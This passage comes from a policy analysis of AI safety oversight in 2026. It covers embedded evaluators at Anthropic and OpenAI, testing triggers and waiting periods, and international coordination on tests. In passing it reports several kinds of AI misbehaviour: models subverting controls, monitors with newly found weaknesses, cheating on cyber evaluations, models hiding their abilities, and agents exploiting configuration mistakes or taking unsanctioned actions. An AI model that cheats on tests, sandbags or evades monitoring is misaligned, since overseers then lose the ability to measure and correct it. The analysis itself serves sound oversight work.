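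Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust because of Anthropic's heavy redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for this assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

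Anthropic's worry about helping other developers is plausible for a study of what makes AI research faster. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. How much the public learns may therefore depend at least as much on the subject of an assessment as on the evaluator's access.

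### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. This follows the method in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This kind of assessment can give a clear answer, but an evaluator who only checks the developer's claims could miss dangers the developer didn't consider.

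METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had already spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. METR has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of the monitors. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

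Transluce, the fourth assessor, is a non-profit research lab that published its terms in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
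| Scope | Safety practices, incidents, models and how the company trains them | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive findings | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
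| Funding | No payment for the first assessment; free tokens | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part, and it can ask assessors to delay publication. A delay gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but it could also keep a finding from the public until after a release.

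The rule on internal models is the most serious restriction, because the main argument for embedding evaluators in companies is that danger can arise long before release. Transluce cannot publish what it learns about these models. OpenAI's board will know more than the public because its Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report.

Apollo's agreement protects OpenAI differently. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects against rumours and misunderstandings, but makes it harder to report that a worried engineer contradicts the official account. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

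Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors, but argues that the pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the accord, which he finds plausible, and did not mention the pledge. A signatory can satisfy the accord's third layer with far less than what two of its leaders had promised earlier that month, and OpenAI can now cite a weaker standard than the pledge. The pilots may still grow into something closer to the pledge, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

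### How independent are the assessors?

Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR passes the financial part fairly easily because it relies on donations, and donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The operational part is harder to meet, because companies provide METR with tokens and the access it needs to do this work.

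Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

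METR's record is evidence against the suspicion that it is lenient with companies it has close ties to. In its May review of Anthropic's first risk report, METR criticized the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In March, a METR employee had also found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. But this record doesn't resolve the concern about authority, and an assessor that expects to be invited back has a reason to be careful in its criticism even if nobody asks it to be.

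According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, another assessor, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work than assessment. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The investment would help with the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives Accenture a large business that depends on continued demand from AI companies. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them.

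Deep access also creates a security problem. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A company can reasonably limit what leaves its building, which is one argument for having evaluators work on its premises, using its equipment.

### The comparison with bank examiners

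Amodei's essay cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks alongside the staff. The reason for placing evaluators inside AI companies is similar, since published documents don't show the risks of either a bank or an AI developer.

Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's assessors, an American bank examiner works for a regulator that can demand records, order a bank to change its practices, impose fines and remove executives. The bank cannot choose its examiner, limit the examination to a six-week pilot or end it. The two AI companies chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them. If METR finds that Anthropic has broken a safety promise, it can publish the finding, subject to redactions, but it cannot make Anthropic act on it.

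METR and Apollo have one advantage over bank examiners, in that they can publish their conclusions and explain what the company held back. Bank examiners' reports are generally confidential, so the public depends on the regulator to act on them. But because publication is the AI assessors' main source of influence, a broad right to redact weakens them more than it would weaken an examiner, who can act on evidence the public never sees.

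Banking also suggests a way to fund evaluators. National banks in the United States pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, and a bank cannot cut its fee because it dislikes an examiner's findings. AI companies could pay into a common fund on similar terms, with someone outside the companies assigning the evaluators. A voluntary fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, but only a law could stop a company from denying them access.

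## Proposals for common tests that tighten as capabilities rise

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under separate agreements. In the second half of 2026, AISI, AI company leaders and independent writers proposed rules that would apply to every frontier developer and become stricter as models improve. Governments that want such rules have to agree on what to test, when, and what happens after a bad result.

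### AISI's proposals of October 2026

At the United Nations on 22 September, the British Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, explains how the institute plans to help. AISI believes that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that these risks now arise earlier, while a company is still developing a model.

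The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that tests just before release come too late for such risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that outside evaluators also continuously examine how a company monitors its own agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators should report at least every quarter.

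AISI wants new technical practices and controls for this earlier stage. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the proposals as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. AISI wants the practices to be voluntary and plans to develop them with companies and other partners until they are established best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

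This order makes sense because a standard that nobody has tried may require the wrong thing, but a company that finds a practice too expensive can decline to take part. Five weeks later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a harder line in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps, including the lack of a legal power to access models, enforceable containment during training, and a power to stop a dangerous project. AISI's work could supply the technical content of rules to fill these gaps, but only Parliament could make companies follow them.

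### Making the tests themselves safe

The incident with Mythos 5, which AISI reported in August 2026, showed that testing can be dangerous too. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. By 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing, though it considered this only the first phase of the work.

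The limits on internet access make tests safer but less realistic. AISI had given the agents access because real attackers have it. A model may also score lower in a closed test for reasons unrelated to its ability. Institutes that want comparable results therefore have to agree on containment as well as on prompts and token budgets, or the institute that takes the bigger risk may get the more realistic score.

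Four days after AISI's proposals, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. Under these practices, people who train or test an agent should give it only the access it needs, tell it the limits of its task, and prepare a quick way to shut it down. They should expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. After an incident, they should notify the government and anyone affected, and they should strengthen the containment and verify that it works before any agent resumes.

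The American guidance also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security, even if no outsider is harmed. The agencies define near misses separately. Institutes would need shared definitions like these to learn from one another's accidents, because an institute that counts only harm to outsiders will appear to have a better record than one that counts everything.

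Joint testing creates another risk, since every institute with access to an unreleased model could leak it. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* covers a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, which found the security of outside evaluators' access "inadequately standardised". Suppose that each institute has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, and that these chances are independent. If all ten members of the Network have access, the chance of at least one leak is

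1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

or nearly ten times the risk with a single tester. The 1 per cent is invented, but the multiplication is a reason not to send every model to every member. A common procedure would have to specify who may test a model, how they must contain it, and who decides when testing can resume after an accident.

### When stricter tests should begin

Governments could tie stricter tests to the computing power used in training, to measured capability, or to the use of a model in building its successor.

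| Trigger | When a regulator could know | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before or during training | Easy to count | Misses gains from better algorithms |
| Measured capability | After tests on a trained version | Closest to the danger itself | Depends on how well testers elicit the ability |
| Use in building a successor | When staff start using the model | Applies long before release | Hard to see from outside the company |

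Legislators have mostly set thresholds based on computing power, at 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. This weakens the case for relying on compute thresholds, since a rule that required strict tests only above 10^26 operations would have missed most of these models, and a regulator who relied on public estimates might not have noticed.

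Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today will take

10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

operations in two years, and soon afterwards it will drop below the EU's threshold as well. A government could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but it would have to guess the rate of improvement. Computing power is still useful as an early warning. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total supply may reveal more than the size of any one training run.

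OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure in November. Developers would each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

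Companies can easily record loss, and it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay at the agreed limit while its models kept getting better at hacking. Loss also depends on the text a company uses and how it divides that text into tokens, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

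Capability tests avoid this problem because they measure the finished skill. In its first year, AISI chose models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. That rule keeps up with progress automatically, but it leaves out a model that is slightly behind the leaders and still dangerous. Misleading scores are another problem. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Strict tests can be triggered too early if a model cheats, or too late if it hides its ability.

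Capability tests also come after a model exists, when staff may already be using it to help build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measures. The public would struggle to check their work if companies redact as much as Anthropic did from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed.

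### A waiting period that grows

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes making developers wait before using a new model internally. During training, a developer would regularly save a version of the model, called a checkpoint, and send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. The hash would let the auditor confirm later which version the company is using, without ever holding the weights. For the next X days, the company would be allowed to use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

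Legislators would initially set X at 10 days and might later raise it to 90. More capable models need longer tests, according to the post, because some problems appear only when many agents work together or when one works for a long time. If Larkspur, the invented company, files a checkpoint on 1 March, its researchers could start using it on 11 March under a 10-day wait or on 30 May under a 90-day wait. Larkspur could keep training the model in the meantime. Banning further training would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints and save up improvements to apply all at once later.

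The wait would apply once a checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Models below a minimum capability level would be exempt. Suppose "substantially" means 10 per cent better on an agreed score, and Larkspur improves its models by 6 per cent at a time. If the auditor compared each model with the one just before it, Larkspur would never have to wait. If the auditor instead used the last model that waited, the total gain after two improvements would be 12.4 per cent (1.06² − 1), and Larkspur would have to wait.

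An auditor can use the hash to confirm which checkpoint the company filed, but would need logs or evaluators inside the company to confirm that nobody is using an unfiled one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much longer delay, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

These triggers would work better together than alone. A company with a large computing budget could be required to register with the regulator, capability scores could determine how thorough the tests must be, and a plan to use the model in research could set the deadline for finishing them.

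### Amodei's plan and the employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools would need to include ways to measure progress inside a company, because otherwise no developer can be sure that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace.

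Amodei had already called for government testing in June, when he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He wanted frontier models to undergo technical tests as aeroplanes do, with the government able to block the release of a model that fails. By September he wanted to slow development itself. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. He wanted embedded evaluators, and he wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

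Amodei's November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic is trying voluntarily. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lotz reports that he wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

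David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. If the tests cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies would solve this only if none of them could build a dangerous model.

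The objection is weaker against the parts of the plan that depend on capability, because the waiting period and the power to block training would affect the leading developers first, including Anthropic. It is stronger if those developers help write tests that their rivals cannot see. Governments could reduce the problem by paying for small developers' tests and publishing the rules. Separately, Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

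Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to slow down can look like an agreement to restrict supply. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce found in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

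The antitrust risk depends on who sets the limit. If companies negotiate a common limit among themselves, plaintiffs can challenge the agreement, and Pachocki's suggestion that each company adopt it individually may not fully protect them. If a legislature sets the limit, companies that comply are obeying the law, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby jointly for legislation. The antitrust objection is therefore a reason to prefer Amodei's legislation to a private pact.

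### How governments could share the work

Even if each government passed such a law, a company could face ten different sets of tests. The simplest remedy would be for every institute to follow one protocol, and the Network's July guidance is a start. Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, thinks AI is improving faster than anyone's capacity to check it. He argues for public, standardised testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). But other countries cannot adopt the standards for the American government's voluntary cyber tests, which are classified, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

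Mutual recognition has a useful precedent in the chemical industry. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted chemical safety data from one another's laboratories under a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The laboratories must follow the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, and national inspectors check that they do. Countries outside the OECD, such as India and Singapore, have also joined. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical.

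That last feature would suit AI, because governments disagree about how much risk to accept. Britain could use American test results without accepting an American decision to allow a release. AI institutes have the beginnings of common test guidelines, but they have no inspectors to check one another's laboratories. Unlike chemicals, AI models also change as companies update them, and testers keep finding better ways to elicit the models' abilities. Countries would therefore have to recognise results only for one exact version, which a hash could identify, and only for a limited time.

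They would also have to see the results. In *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, Hsiao (2026) reported in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. CAISI could still share results privately with allies. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so public cooperation had not ended entirely. A rival country's model may be the easiest to report on together, since neither government has a domestic company to protect.

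Institutes could also divide the work by expertise, with each one testing the risks it knows best. This could build on AISI's bilateral agreements or joint statements with several countries, including the United States, France, Germany and Australia. Fewer institutes would need access to each model, which would reduce the risk of a leak. The drawback is the loss of a second opinion, which mattered in 2024 when American and British hacking tests ranked o1 differently. AISI's pause in August illustrates another weakness, which is that if only one institute tests for a certain danger, that testing stops while the institute is closed for repairs.

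Formal standards would last longest, because laws and contracts can refer to them. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. But an international standard typically takes about three years to write, and AISI has found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every few months. If that length doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold in three years. A standard should therefore cover things that change slowly, such as how to record a test, contain an agent and report uncertainty. Governments could keep the tasks and danger levels in a separate list that they update several times a year.

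Of these options, the OECD model requires the least agreement among governments that distrust one another's judgement. They must agree on how to produce evidence, but each remains free to decide how to act on it. The model would not have settled the 2026 access dispute, but it would have given AISI some evidence to use while it waited.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China is not a member of the Network, so any common test that included its companies would need a separate agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel, which he called a hotline.

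Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

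Neither government has announced a shared test, a common danger threshold, or an arrangement to accept the other's results. The incident channel could help after an accident, but it does not oblige either country to look for dangerous abilities beforehand. It will also have limited use until the two sides agree on what counts as an incident. The American definition of a control incident could be a starting point.

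Western institutes can test some Chinese models without an agreement. AISI has evaluated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. It cannot do the same for models that Chinese companies keep private or have not yet released. Testing before release would matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, but it would require Beijing's cooperation.
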